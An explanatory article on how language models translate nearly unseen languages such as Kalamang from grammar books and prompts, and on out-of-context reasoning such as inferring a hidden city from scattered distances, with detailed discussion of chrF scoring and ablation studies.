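# How Language Models Learn New Languages and Unstated Facts from Small or Scattered Data

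## What counts as learning from minimal or scattered data?

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. They owe most of their abilities to training on enormous amounts of writing, in which common facts appear many times. More recently, researchers have studied what a model can do with a language when almost nothing about it exists in writing, and whether a model can infer a fact that thousands of documents imply but none contains.

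The first concerns Kalamang, a Papuan language of Indonesia with about 200 speakers. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that could take in far more text at once than its predecessors, and used Kalamang to demonstrate this. Gartenberg (2024), in *What is a long context window?*, quotes the Google DeepMind researcher Machel Reid on the result. The model could not translate into Kalamang when simply asked to, but when also given a grammar manual and some example sentences, it translated from English about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. This is Google's own account, and versions of it differ on what the model received. Pichai and Hassabis, in *Our next-generation model*, mention only the manual. Google's guide for software developers, *Long context*, lists a 500-page reference grammar, a dictionary and about 400 parallel sentences (sentences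 paired with their translations), so the popular claim that the model learned a language "from one grammar book" slightly overstates what it did.

In the second case, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on short documents about a place labelled "City 50337". One document gave its distance from Santiago as 11,800 kilometres. Others gave compass directions, and none identified the place. The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, without repeating any of the distances, and it could answer that the city was Paris. The model had some help from an instruction, attached to every document and question, which explained that a company used such numbers as codes for real cities.

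The evidence in both cases was limited or indirect. The Kalamang material was in the model's prompt while it translated, but the distances to City 50337 were not in the prompt when the model named Paris. A few basic terms describe this difference precisely.

### Training, prompts and written reasoning

Models process text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Researchers measure the length of a document and the size of a training corpus in tokens.

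A model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly its internal processing units affect one another. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The trained model cannot look up its training documents, so anything it retains from them is stored in the weights.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large general corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, which changes the weights again. For example, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on their distance data.

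The prompt is the text that a user or developer gives to a trained model. It must fit within the model's context window, the number of tokens the model can process at once. Earlier Gemini models had a window of 32,000 tokens, while Gemini 1.5 Pro could handle up to a million, which made room for a whole reference grammar. In-context learning means learning from material in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. It lasts only while the material stays in the prompt, so after the Kalamang session ends, the model is no better at translating Kalamang for the next user than it was before.

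Chain of thought is the series of reasoning steps that a model writes out before its answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so the model can break a long problem into shorter ones. People can also inspect the steps if the developer makes them visible. Developers now train some models, known as reasoning systems, to write such steps at length, but the model that named Paris did so without writing any.

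### Out-of-context reasoning

Out-of-context reasoning is when a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial inference, but the inference does not appear in the prompt or the output. The term has two main uses, which require different things of a model.

One is combining known facts. Suppose someone asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The answer is Camilo José Cela. If the model first writes that Swift was born in 1989, and then that Cela won the prize in 1989, it has reasoned in context, and anyone can read its steps. If the user demands an immediate answer and the model still names Cela, the linking step (the year) isn't written anywhere. Researchers presume that the model combined the two facts during a forward pass, which is a single run of the calculation that predicts the next token from the text so far. They call this a two-hop question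 because one fact supplies the subject of the other. The pretraining corpus very likely contained explicit statements of both facts, in unrelated documents.

The other use is inferring a fact from many documents when none of them states it. For example, the distance from City 50337 to Santiago places the city somewhere on a large circle around Santiago. A second distance, from a city on another continent, gives a second circle, and the two circles cross at no more than two points. A third distance usually determines which point is correct. The real task required more than this, because the researchers rounded the distances and added random errors of up to 200 kilometres. No single document is enough to locate the city, and the model never has two of them together in its prompt when it is asked about the city.

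Treutlein and colleagues define this second form in terms of a latent fact *z*, which the training data imply but never state. Here *z* is the identity of City 50337. They use *z* to generate training documents *D* and, separately, test questions *Q*. The questions must differ in form from the documents and must be ones a model can answer well only if it has learned *z*. A question about which country City 50337 is in qualifies, but another question about distances would not. The reasoning is out of context because nothing from *D* appears in the prompt at test time, and inductive because the model can infer *z* only by combining many documents.

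A single question can require both forms. Treutlein and colleagues also asked what people commonly eat in City 50337. To answer, the model needs to have induced that the city is in France, and must then combine that with what it learned about French food in pretraining.

Some researchers count arithmetic without written steps as out-of-context reasoning, even though the numbers are in the prompt. A stricter definition also requires the evidence to be missing from the prompt. The stricter definition is more useful for comparing the two opening cases because it includes City 50337 but clearly excludes Kalamang, where the grammar is in the prompt even if the model writes no reasoning.

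Researchers in the field readily admit that they often can't tell for certain whether a model reasoned or remembered. A trivia page somewhere on the web may link Swift's birth year to Cela, for example, and a model that had learned the link from that page would not need to infer it. Researchers usually guard against this by choosing combinations so odd that hardly anyone would have written them down, which makes memorization unlikely but doesn't rule it out. An invented label such as "City 50337", where the number is random, is a better safeguard because no earlier text could have paired it with Paris. However, a model could still get the answer by a lucky guess, and Paris is a city that both people and models would guess early.

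### New data and total data

"Minimal data" can refer to the amount of new data a task supplies, such as a grammar, a word list, or a set of distances. It can also refer to the amount of data the model has processed in total, including pretraining data. People often switch between these meanings when arguing about how efficiently models learn.

The new data for Kalamang are small by any measure. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, measured the text of the grammar at 99,600 tokens. That is somewhat shorter than an average English novel, since Google estimates that a million tokens hold about eight. Many later experiments use less. *Cartridges* (2025) describes a shortened version of about 50,000 tokens plus 375 parallel sentences, and *SIEVE* (2026) uses a package of similar size.

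The total is another matter. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives the pretraining corpora of several widely used models: about 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2, 15.6 trillion for Llama 3 and 3.1, and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. Aycock and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on parts of the Kalamang book. For each token in the whole book, that model had already processed more than 150 million tokens of other text. (The ratio is rough, since the two counts split words differently.)

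A reported token count may leave out some of the data that contributed to a model. Solar Open 2 was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, but the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers first transplanted part of the weights of an earlier model, Solar Open 1, so the earlier model's training data belong in the total too. They also ran the best part of the corpus through the model a second time, which adds to the number of tokens processed without adding new text.

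The larger quantity determines what the smaller one can achieve. One example sentence that Aycock and colleagues reproduce from the grammar begins *bal se sor=at na*, and the line beneath it labels *sor=at* as "fish=OBJ". That label is useful to a reader who knows English, knows that linguists write OBJ for the object of a verb, and has some idea of how languages mark objects. The grammar doesn't explain any of this, because its author wrote it for other linguists. A pretrained model already has this background, along with whatever it has learned from other languages. About 8 per cent of the Llama 3 corpus, well over a trillion tokens, was multilingual text. The distances to City 50337 also depend on background knowledge. They would be meaningless to a reader who did not know where Santiago was, or that there was a large city where the circles meet.

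Data efficiency means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, so the same experiment can give two answers depending on which data is counted. A model that translates after reading one book looks extremely efficient if only the new data counts, but it may be among the least efficient learners ever built if all its earlier training data counts too. Google's comparison between Gemini and a human learner gave both the same new material, but their earlier exposure to language was entirely unequal. The comparison is therefore a fair test of what each can do with a grammar, but it cannot show which of them needs less experience to become competent at reading grammars.

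It is also hard to know whether the data are new to the model. Aycock and colleagues treat Kalamang as unseen by language models, mainly because the first grammar of the language appeared only in 2022. This inference is reasonable for the models of 2023 and early 2024, and Reid's remark that Gemini could not translate without help supports it. But it is not certain, because the Kalamang dictionary that Aycock and colleagues used dates from 2020, and some material may have been online. *Cartridges* reports "virtually no web presence" for the language and *SIEVE* reports very few resources, but neither reports none. The inference also becomes weaker with each new generation of models, because developers can now collect the grammar and the research on it from the web.

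Outsiders can rarely check what a model was trained on. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the documentation of 41 model releases against a fixed list of disclosure criteria. Thirty-seven adequately documented the size of the training data, but only two met the criterion for the mix of languages. None met the criterion for overlap between training data and test material, although some reported overlap for selected tests. Fourteen releases came with enough access to the data for others to reconstruct the corpus, so a determined researcher could search those corpora for Kalamang. The audit covered only models whose weights are public, which excludes Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-3.5, the models in the two opening cases.

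### Facts that a developer has removed

These distinctions help in designing restricted systems, which are AI systems with a subject deliberately left out of their training data or inputs. The motive is usually safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists removing examples that contain dangerous knowledge as one step developers can take when preparing a training corpus.

Treutlein and colleagues designed their experiment with this practice in mind. A developer might try to keep a model from learning a hazardous fact about biological pathogens by deleting every passage that states it. Evidence for the fact may survive in passages that nobody would think to delete, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. In the experiment, City 50337 stands for the hazardous fact and the distances stand for the protocols. The analogy is weak in one respect, because every document in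 the experiment's dataset bore on a hidden city, whereas clues in an ordinary corpus lie among vast amounts of irrelevant text.

The Kalamang example shows a different gap. Even if a developer removes a subject from the training data completely, a user can put a textbook on it into the prompt, so the restriction holds only if it also covers inputs. In both cases the developer has removed one subject but left trillions of tokens on everything else, and this general background lets the model make sense of a textbook or a scattered clue. Scattered clues are harder to police, because a textbook in a prompt is at least visible. The fine-tuning documents of Treutlein and colleagues, for example, never stated that City 50337 is Paris, so a search for that statement would have found nothing to delete.

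## How well do models translate a language from one grammar book?

Google's Kalamang demonstration used a test called Machine Translation from One Book, published in 2023 by Garrett Tanzer and four colleagues, including Eline Visser, the linguist who wrote the grammar. Kalamang is suitable partly because it has no close relative with many speakers, so a model cannot work it out from a neighbouring language, according to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*. The hope was that the approach would also be useful for other languages. Researchers have found web text in about 1,500 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, while *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 1,904 languages with a detailed grammar of at least 300 pages.

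### The materials and the 2024 result

Besides the grammar and the parallel sentences, the test supplies a bilingual word list with 3,813 entries, by Aycock and colleagues' count. The whole book was too long for many 2023 models to take in at once, so Tanzer and colleagues also prepared shorter versions. *Cartridges* describes one that contains an overview chapter, a table of morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) and the word list. Another, about twice as long, contains the chapters that Tanzer and colleagues thought most important for translation. The model then translates 50 sentences from English into Kalamang and 50 in the other direction.

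Tanzer took the test himself. He read the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated over several weeks with access to the parallel sentences and the internet. A native speaker's score would have been an unfair standard, because the materials may not contain enough information for anyone to match it.

The usual metric is chrF, which runs from 0 to 100. Translating into Kalamang, Tanzer, the human learner, scored 57.0 and the best model of 2023 scored 45.8. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the whole grammar in its context window, scored 59.1. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* quotes a sceptic of Google's comparison with a human learner, who asked on X whether any of the 200 people able to judge the translations had assessed them.

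The score seems reliable. Shaw and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and got 57 or 58 (their text and table differ). The same model scored 17 without any materials. So the book and its companion files raise the score greatly, and models from more than one company can use them. Judging the quality of a translation that scores 59 requires knowing what chrF counts.

### What chrF measures

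Maja Popović proposed chrF in 2015. It scores a translation by counting the short runs of characters it shares with a reference translation, so a word with the right stem but the wrong ending still gets partial credit.

The calculation ignores spaces. It lists every single character in both texts, then every run of two characters, and so on up to six. For each length, precision is the share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the output. Averaging over the six lengths gives *P* and *R*, and the score is:

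chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × *P* × *R* ÷ (β² × *P* + *R*)

The constant β sets the weight of recall. Its usual value is 2, which makes leaving something out cost more than adding something unnecessary.

In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to use reference material in its prompt. The model translated one Kalamang sentence as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold." The reference translation is "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold."

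| Length of run | Runs in output | Runs in reference | Shared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 33 | 26 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 31 | 32 | 18 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 30 | 31 | 13 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 29 | 30 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 28 | 29 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 27 | 28 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Average | | | | 0.434 | 0.421 |

With these averages, the formula gives about 42. Šnajdr and colleagues call the translation near-perfect, and most readers would probably accept it apart from the tense. Another of their models wrote "Rustam wants to wash his hands", which is a worse translation because it leaves out the cold, and the same calculation correctly gives it a lower score, about 30.

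Deleting one letter from the reference produces "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt old." This sentence gives the wrong reason for not bathing, yet it scores 89, more than twice as much as the good paraphrase. chrF measures how closely a translation's spelling matches the reference, which is only loosely related to whether the meaning matches.

chrF takes little account of word order. Aycock and colleagues object in particular that it takes none, which is slightly too strong, since a run of six characters can span two or three short words. The Kalamang grammar includes a sentence that means "The dog has bitten the fish." The translation "The fish has bitten the dog" would score 75. It would still score 73 on chrF++, the metric Aycock and colleagues prefer, which also counts shared words and pairs of words.

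### Doubts about the human comparison

Tanzer is an odd human baseline because he could learn from the test sentences as he worked through them over several weeks. Google also asked him to rate the model's translations alongside his own, although he isn't fluent in Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues point out that this could have biased the ratings. They didn't solve the problem either, because they found it infeasible to engage proficient speakers and relied on automatic scores. The sceptic on X had a point, and later work on Kalamang hasn't really answered it.

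The test is also very small compared with standard translation tests, which use between 500 and 1,000 sentences. Shaw and colleagues estimated that random variation in GPT-4.1's Kalamang score has a standard deviation of three points. Gemini's lead over Tanzer was 2.1 points, so the scores support only the claim that Gemini translates about as well as Tanzer.

Translating about as well as Tanzer is a modest achievement, because the sentences are short and easy. Aycock and colleagues used Google Translate to put them into Dutch, German, French and Spanish, then had Gemini 1.5 Flash translate those versions with no help. It scored far higher than it ever did on Kalamang, where its best results stayed below 50 chrF++. Its lower scores on Kalamang evidently came from the language rather than the content of the sentences.

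Scores fall sharply on harder sentences. Shaw and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a dictionary and a 373-page grammar of Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers around Lake Chad. Little digital text exists in Kanuri, but it is not an unseen language, since Google Translate has covered it since 2024. The model scored 27 chrF on simple sentences from a language-teaching handbook and 18 on sentences written for the experiment to be as long and complex as ordinary prose. A linguist who did the same task from the same books scored 19.

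Native speakers then compared these translations with ones made by other native speakers. On a scale where 100 would mean that the judges could not tell the two apart, GPT-4.1 scored 9 for fluency. To measure accuracy, the native speakers translated everything back into English, and an English speaker chose the version closer to the original. The model scored 21 on this test. The linguist scored 12 for fluency and 27 for accuracy, and the differences from the model's scores are within the margin of error. One English sentence advised staying away from a person who shouts in public. One of the model's translations of it was translated back as "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed."

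The finding that the model and the human learner perform about equally therefore holds in a second language, this time with fluent judges. But it means less than it seemed to in 2024, because both do badly on realistic sentences.

### Whether newer models have seen the test

Newer models may have trained on both the Kalamang grammar and the test itself, which appeared in 2023. If a model has trained on the test sentences and their translations, its score may partly reflect memorization. A model that has trained only on the grammar or the dictionary may still translate without having memorized the answers, but the experiment no longer shows what it can learn from a prompt. Researchers call both problems contamination. *SIEVE* prints no examples from the test to avoid making contamination worse.

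Asking a model to translate without any materials helps show whether it already knows the language. GPT-4.1 scored 17 on Kalamang this way, close to the 14 to 16 it scored on Kanuri, which suggests that it knew almost no Kalamang in 2025. A low score rules out fluent knowledge, but the model may still have retained fragments of the language that become useful only once a dictionary in the prompt fills the gaps.

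### Ten familiar languages in disguise

An invented language can test a model on a language it has not seen in training, provided that the language behaves like a real one. Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *RASHID*, made ten such languages from German, Turkish, French, Spanish, Telugu, Hindi, Marathi, Vietnamese, Czech and Polish. For each, they used a fixed table to replace every letter with another, vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants. The Spanish *Esta es una frase de ejemplo* ("This is an example sentence") becomes *Okjí ok áfí plíko yo osoñztó*. The grammar, idioms and word frequencies stay the same, but no documents exist in the new language. The researchers can also reverse the table to turn the model's output back into the original language, then evaluate it with tools that small languages lack.

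They tested mainly GPT-5.1, on 100 texts per language from WMT24++, a collection of paragraph-length passages that includes news, literary prose, social media posts and transcribed speech. The prompt introduced each language under an invented name and stated its family, for example "a newly discovered Romance language". It also listed the names of people and places, which a reader would recognise in a real language. The researchers then added materials one layer at a time:

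- dictionary meanings for the words in the passage
- three translated examples, chosen for their similarity to the passage
- dictionary entries for the base forms of inflected words
- the part of speech and grammatical features of each word
- a short profile of the language's syntax, covering matters such as whether the verb comes before the object

To check whether GPT-5.1 could simply crack the cipher, Bafna and colleagues asked it to do so on 150 passages, with step-by-step instructions. It usually guessed that the hidden language was English, and its attempts to recover the original text were close to random.

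For the main results, a second language model scored the translations. It lists the errors in each one and gives 5 penalty points for a minor error, 10 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, up to a maximum total of 25. With every layer of material in the prompt, 11.9 per cent of translations into English and 1 per cent of translations out of English scored below this maximum.

This is a harsh way to mark. Five minor errors lower the score as much as one critical error, and a paragraph has far more room for minor errors than a Kalamang test sentence. Bafna and colleagues checked a small sample of the marking and found that the marker sometimes penalised harmless differences of style. The low percentages may therefore exaggerate the models' failure. But Bafna and colleagues also read outputs in languages they speak fluently, and judged them unusable for practical purposes in both translation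 directions.

chrF would have left a kinder impression. In the sample that they used for the cipher check, the fully equipped prompt averaged 42 chrF into English. GPT-5.1 averaged 61 on the same passages in their undisguised languages, and 26 when it had nothing but the disguised text and wrote fluent English about something else entirely. By chrF the materials took the model nearly half of the way from ignorance to competence.

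The 26 points for irrelevant English are a reason to re-examine older claims. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) discusses a 2024 study, co-written by Anastasopoulos, in which models used dictionaries and grammars to translate 16 languages. It describes the translations into English from languages such as Chuvash, Dogri and Kalamang, which had chrF++ scores between 25 and 55, as "almost usable". That may be fair for scores near 55, but scores near 25 are close to what a long passage can earn just for being in English.

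*RASHID*'s results don't show that Google's Kalamang results were wrong, because the two tests differ. *RASHID* uses much longer passages and gives the model only three translated examples and about a page of syntax, whereas Gemini had about 400 parallel sentences and a grammar book containing over a thousand more. *RASHID*'s dictionaries also have gaps, and translations into English improved markedly when the researchers replaced them with one that covered nearly every word form. In other ways *RASHID*'s test should be easier, because the three examples come from the same collection as the test passages and the disguised language keeps the grammar of a language that GPT-5.1 knows well.

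GPT-5.1 may also have done little reasoning before it answered. Bafna and colleagues ran it on its default settings, told it to respond only with the translation, and left chain of thought to later research. That instruction would not by itself prevent hidden reasoning, but the experiment was not designed to measure how much reasoning helps. This is a serious gap, because a human learner doing the same task looks up words, checks endings and revises the sentence. The 11.9 per cent is best read as a result for quick answers from limited materials.

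### Why understanding outruns generation

The scoring method understates the gap in *RASHID* between translating into English and translating out of it. Each added layer of material somewhat improved translation into English. But when translating out of English, GPT-5.1 with all the material scored almost the same on measures of meaning as a crude program that replaces each word with its first dictionary equivalent.

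A model translating into English can already write fluent English. Given the meanings of the words, it can arrange them into the most plausible sentence, using general knowledge about the world in place of much of the source language's grammar. If the words are *dog*, *bite* and *postman*, it will rarely need a case ending to work out who bit whom. Bafna and colleagues found that nearly all of the improvement in translation into English came from fewer errors of meaning. The English was fluent from the start, even when it was unrelated to the source text.

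The model doesn't have that help in the other direction. It has to choose the right sense of each word, inflect it, and put it in the right place, in a language for which it has three examples and a summary. When GPT-5.1 translated "firm famous for sausage" into disguised French, it took the wrong sense of "firm" from the dictionary and produced the equivalent of "farm celebrity for sausage". "In other words" became "inside other words". In disguised Turkish, "I hear nobody ask" came out as four bare dictionary forms and a pronoun, with none of the endings that Turkish needs to show who does what. The syntax profile helped with word order in simple phrases, but the model stopped following it as sentences grew longer.

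One remedy supports this explanation. Bafna and colleagues first had the English translated into a well-known relative of the target language, such as French for disguised Spanish, then gave GPT-5.1 the French version and a French word list. Human judges preferred the resulting word order in all three languages where they compared the two methods. Much of the French phrasing and word order already suited Spanish, so the model had less to work out itself. The translations were still poor overall.

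The Kalamang scores don't show this asymmetry. In experiments by Aycock and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 44 chrF++ into Kalamang and 46 into English when given the whole grammar and 400 parallel sentences. Short sentences probably narrow the gap because they have fewer words to arrange. But the two scores aren't really comparable, because they measure overlap with texts in different languages, and chrF seems to be least reliable for translation out of English, the harder direction. In *RASHID*, the word-for-word program made progress in that direction according to chrF, but not according to either of the other measures. Gemini's well-known score of 59.1 was a chrF score for translation into Kalamang. It may well reflect real skill, since Gemini had much richer materials, but a chrF score is weak evidence of that without assessments by fluent readers.

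There is little evidence on newer models. The latest Kalamang scores appear to be from Šnajdr and colleagues, who in June 2026 published results for models with three or four billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Their best model, trained with reinforcement learning to use the materials in its prompt, scored 35 chrF into Kalamang and 38 into English. These scores are well below Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 2024, as one would expect from such a small model. No comparable scores seem to be public for the leading models of 2026, on either Kalamang or the disguised languages.

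## Which parts of the grammar book do models use?

The Kalamang book and its companion files greatly raise a model's translation scores, but the scores don't show which parts the model used. A reference grammar contains English explanations of a language's rules and example sentences with translations. A model could work from the rules, or skip them and imitate the examples. Aycock and colleagues separated the explanations from the examples to find out.

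### Splitting the book

Linguists usually print an example sentence with an interlinear gloss, a line that gives the meaning or function of each piece of the sentence. Here is one from the Kalamang grammar:

| Kalamang | *bal* | *se* | *sor=at* | *koraru* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | dog | IAM | fish=OBJ | bite |

The translation underneath is "The dog has bitten the fish." The equals sign attaches a small grammatical element to a word, here *=at*, which marks the fish as the object. IAM labels a marker for events that have already happened. A reader who knows these conventions learns the words for dog, fish and bite from this one example, and that Kalamang marks its objects and puts the verb last.

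The explanations are ordinary academic prose. One passage says that *lenget*, "villager", comes from *leng*, "village", and becomes *lenget=at* when it is the last word of an object phrase.

Aycock and colleagues used the book's formatting to extract the glossed examples and any words or phrases printed beside a translation. These made up less than a fifth of the text, and they counted everything else as explanation. They then combined the benchmark's two sets of 50 sentences and had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model in Google's demonstration, translate all 100 in both directions. Only the material in the prompt changed between runs. They scored the translations with chrF++.

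| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only, as the book prints them | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with each line labelled | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Examples without glosses | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
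| Five retrieved examples per word | 850 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Removing the explanations shortened the prompt by four-fifths. It lowered scores for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points and did not lower scores for translation into English. When the researchers also tidied the examples so that every line had a label such as "Interlinear gloss", the loss into Kalamang shrank to 0.7 points. Removing the examples instead of the explanations lowered scores by 11.8 points into Kalamang and 6.9 into English.

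The best score for translating into Kalamang came from a prompt less than a hundredth as long as the book. For each word of the sentence to be translated, a program retrieved the five examples from the book with the most similar spelling. Gemini did far better with these examples than with the full set of unglossed examples the program chose them from.

Sometimes the explanations made translations worse. The reference translation of one Kalamang sentence is "He has a kidney-disease." With the examples alone, Gemini wrote "He is sick." With the whole book, it wrote "He/She is not sick", which reverses the meaning. The "He/She" copies how a grammarian writes about a pronoun without gender.

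Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned NLLB-1.3B, a small model built only for translation, on the unglossed examples, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. Without any explanations, NLLB scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. It did worse than Gemini when translating into English.

### Grammar or leaked vocabulary?

The explanations did help when Gemini had nothing else, roughly doubling its score in both directions. Gemini may have learned some grammar from them, but they also include Kalamang words with their meanings, as in the passage about villagers, so the gain could come from vocabulary that remained after the split.

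Aycock and colleagues measured each prompt's vocabulary coverage, meaning the share of distinct Kalamang words in the reference translations that appeared anywhere in the prompt. Coverage was 35 per cent for the explanations, 41 per cent for the examples and 46 per cent for the whole book. When they fitted a straight line to the scores of all 17 set-ups they had tried, coverage alone accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in scores into Kalamang. The explanations scored 22.6, below the roughly 27 predicted from their coverage, so they gave no benefit beyond their vocabulary that could be credited to grammar. The plain word list also supports this reading, since it beat the explanations in both directions despite containing no sentences or rules.

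The link between word coverage and scores is weaker than it looks, because it depends on three of the 17 set-ups, which had zero coverage and very low scores. Without them, coverage accounts for a little over half of the variation in the published figures. Coverage also cannot explain why five retrieved examples per word beat the full set of examples by 12 points, since both have the same coverage in the published counts. The measure makes little sense for translation into English, because it counts English words in the prompt and Gemini hardly needed those.

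A bigger complication is that the glosses contain both vocabulary and grammar. A gloss shows which Kalamang word means "fish", and also that *=at* marks an object. Adding glosses to the examples raised the score for translation into Kalamang from 26.6 to 33.7, but the experiment doesn't show which kind of information helped. It shows that Gemini gained little from *prose about* grammar when it already had examples that contained grammatical information, which is a narrower result than the usual summary that models ignore grammar.

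Chance also affects these scores. Aycock and colleagues cite a finding that two systems need to differ by about three chrF points before more than nine in ten people agree on which is better. The gap of 0.7 points is far below that, and the original gap of 3.6 is only just above it. But larger tests gave similar results. On 1,012 sentences, Gemini scored 26.6 translating into Guarani with no help, because it already knew some of the language. A full Guarani grammar lowered this to 22.2 and the explanations alone to 19.3, while the examples alone left it almost unchanged at 25.8. Nepali scores hardly changed, whatever the prompt contained.

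### Tasks that depend on grammar

Translation may be a poor test of whether a model has learned grammar, because a translator who knows the right words can guess much of the rest. Aycock and colleagues therefore tried two other tasks.

In one test, Gemini had to tell a genuine Kalamang sentence from a scrambled version of it. The scrambling ranged from swapping two neighbouring words to shuffling the whole sentence. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and in English Gemini scored 99 or 100 per cent. In Kalamang, its scores with the book's examples alone were at least as high as with the whole book, and up to 18 percentage points higher than with the explanations alone. Adding a different kind of grammatical information to the examples raised accuracy by up to three points. The researchers took this information from Grambank, a database that records the features of languages as answers to standard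 questions. One entry, for example, records that Kalamang has no definite or specific articles.

The other task was to write the gloss for a sentence already divided into its parts. Gemini labelled 45.4 per cent of the parts correctly with the examples, 40.1 per cent with the whole book and 21.0 per cent with the explanations. With the examples plus Grambank entries, it got 46.1 per cent. A simple program that always picks the most frequent label got 44.0 per cent.

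Aycock and colleagues conclude that models can use grammar if it comes in a useful form and the task calls for it. The evidence for this is thin. A gain of 0.7 points on a test of 447 words could easily be chance, and three points on the scrambling task is about three sentences. The evidence that the explanations fail is much stronger, because models given them did badly even at writing glosses, the task closest to what the grammar's author was doing.

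### Training a model to use its materials

Gemini had no special training in reading grammars. In June 2026, Šnajdr and colleagues asked whether a model could learn this skill on some languages and apply it to others. They trained small models on four varieties of Romansh and seven other languages, most of them with published grammars and little else. Each prompt contained a short profile of the language, two dictionary entries for each word, three or five parallel sentences, two passages from a grammar if one existed, and a request to reason step by step before translating.

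They compared two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the reference translation word for word. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes several attempts at the same sentence, and an algorithm scores each one and makes the better ones more likely in future. The score, or reward, was the chrF of the final translation, and the reasoning before it earned nothing. For each attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, the algorithm computes:

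*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) ÷ *σ*

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group of attempts. If four attempts score 20, 30, 30 and 40, their values of *A* are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training then makes the first attempt less likely and the last more likely.

The models then translated into five languages from families outside the training set. Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, scored 25.6 chrF into Kalamang before training, 28.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 34.6 after reinforcement learning. Its average for the other four languages (Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin) was 16.5 before training, which supervised fine-tuning lowered to 4.4 and reinforcement learning raised to 24.8. The supervised model did better on the Romansh varieties used in training, and its lead grew when the researchers removed the reference material. It seems to have memorised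 Romansh and lost some of its ability to use a prompt.

Reinforcement learning taught the model to use its materials, but it still got almost nothing from the grammar passages. Šnajdr and colleagues repeated the training with one component missing from every prompt. Removing the grammar passages lowered the score by 1.5 points for translation into Kalamang and 0.2 points for translation into English. Removing the parallel sentences lowered it by 7.3 and 9.1 points, and removing the dictionary lowered it by 8.4 and 7.0.

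The training may have encouraged this. Because chrF gives little weight to word order, a model gains more from looking up words than from ordering them correctly. The model also saw only two grammar passages at a time, which a program chose because their spelling overlapped with the sentence. This method might not find the passage on how to mark an object for a sentence about a dog biting a fish, since the two have no particular spelling in common.

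### Giving the model the right rule

*Read it in Two Steps* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test in which models don't need to know the vocabulary or find the relevant passage. It used 109 grammar rules from two textbooks of Zhuang, a language of China that current models have barely learned. Each rule came with a few short phrases or sentences, 608 in all, that require the rule to translate correctly. One rule says that an adjective follows its noun, so "yellow hair" is *byoem henj*, literally "hair yellow". The prompt always gave the meaning of every word.

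The researchers also asked GPT-4o to rewrite each rule as a short program. The program for adjectives finds the adjective and the noun, joins them with the noun first, and translates the rest. It never runs. The translating model only reads it, in place of the sentence in the textbook. These are the chrF++ scores of Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024:

| Material besides the word meanings | Chinese to Zhuang | Zhuang to Chinese |
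|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 28.3 |
| An irrelevant rule | 49.3 | 29.0 |
| The necessary rule, in prose | 78.7 | 50.5 |
| The necessary rule, as code | 86.7 | 61.1 |
| Two examples of the rule | 80.1 | 61.3 |
| The rule in prose and two examples | 91.0 | 68.0 |
| The rule as code and two examples | 91.6 | 71.4 |

This is clear evidence that a model can follow a written rule of grammar. An irrelevant rule had almost no effect, so the gain came from the rule's content. Leaked vocabulary cannot explain the gain, because the model had all the vocabulary from the start. Two well-chosen examples worked at least as well as the prose rule, which fits the Kalamang results, but adding the rule to those examples still raised the score by seven to eleven points.

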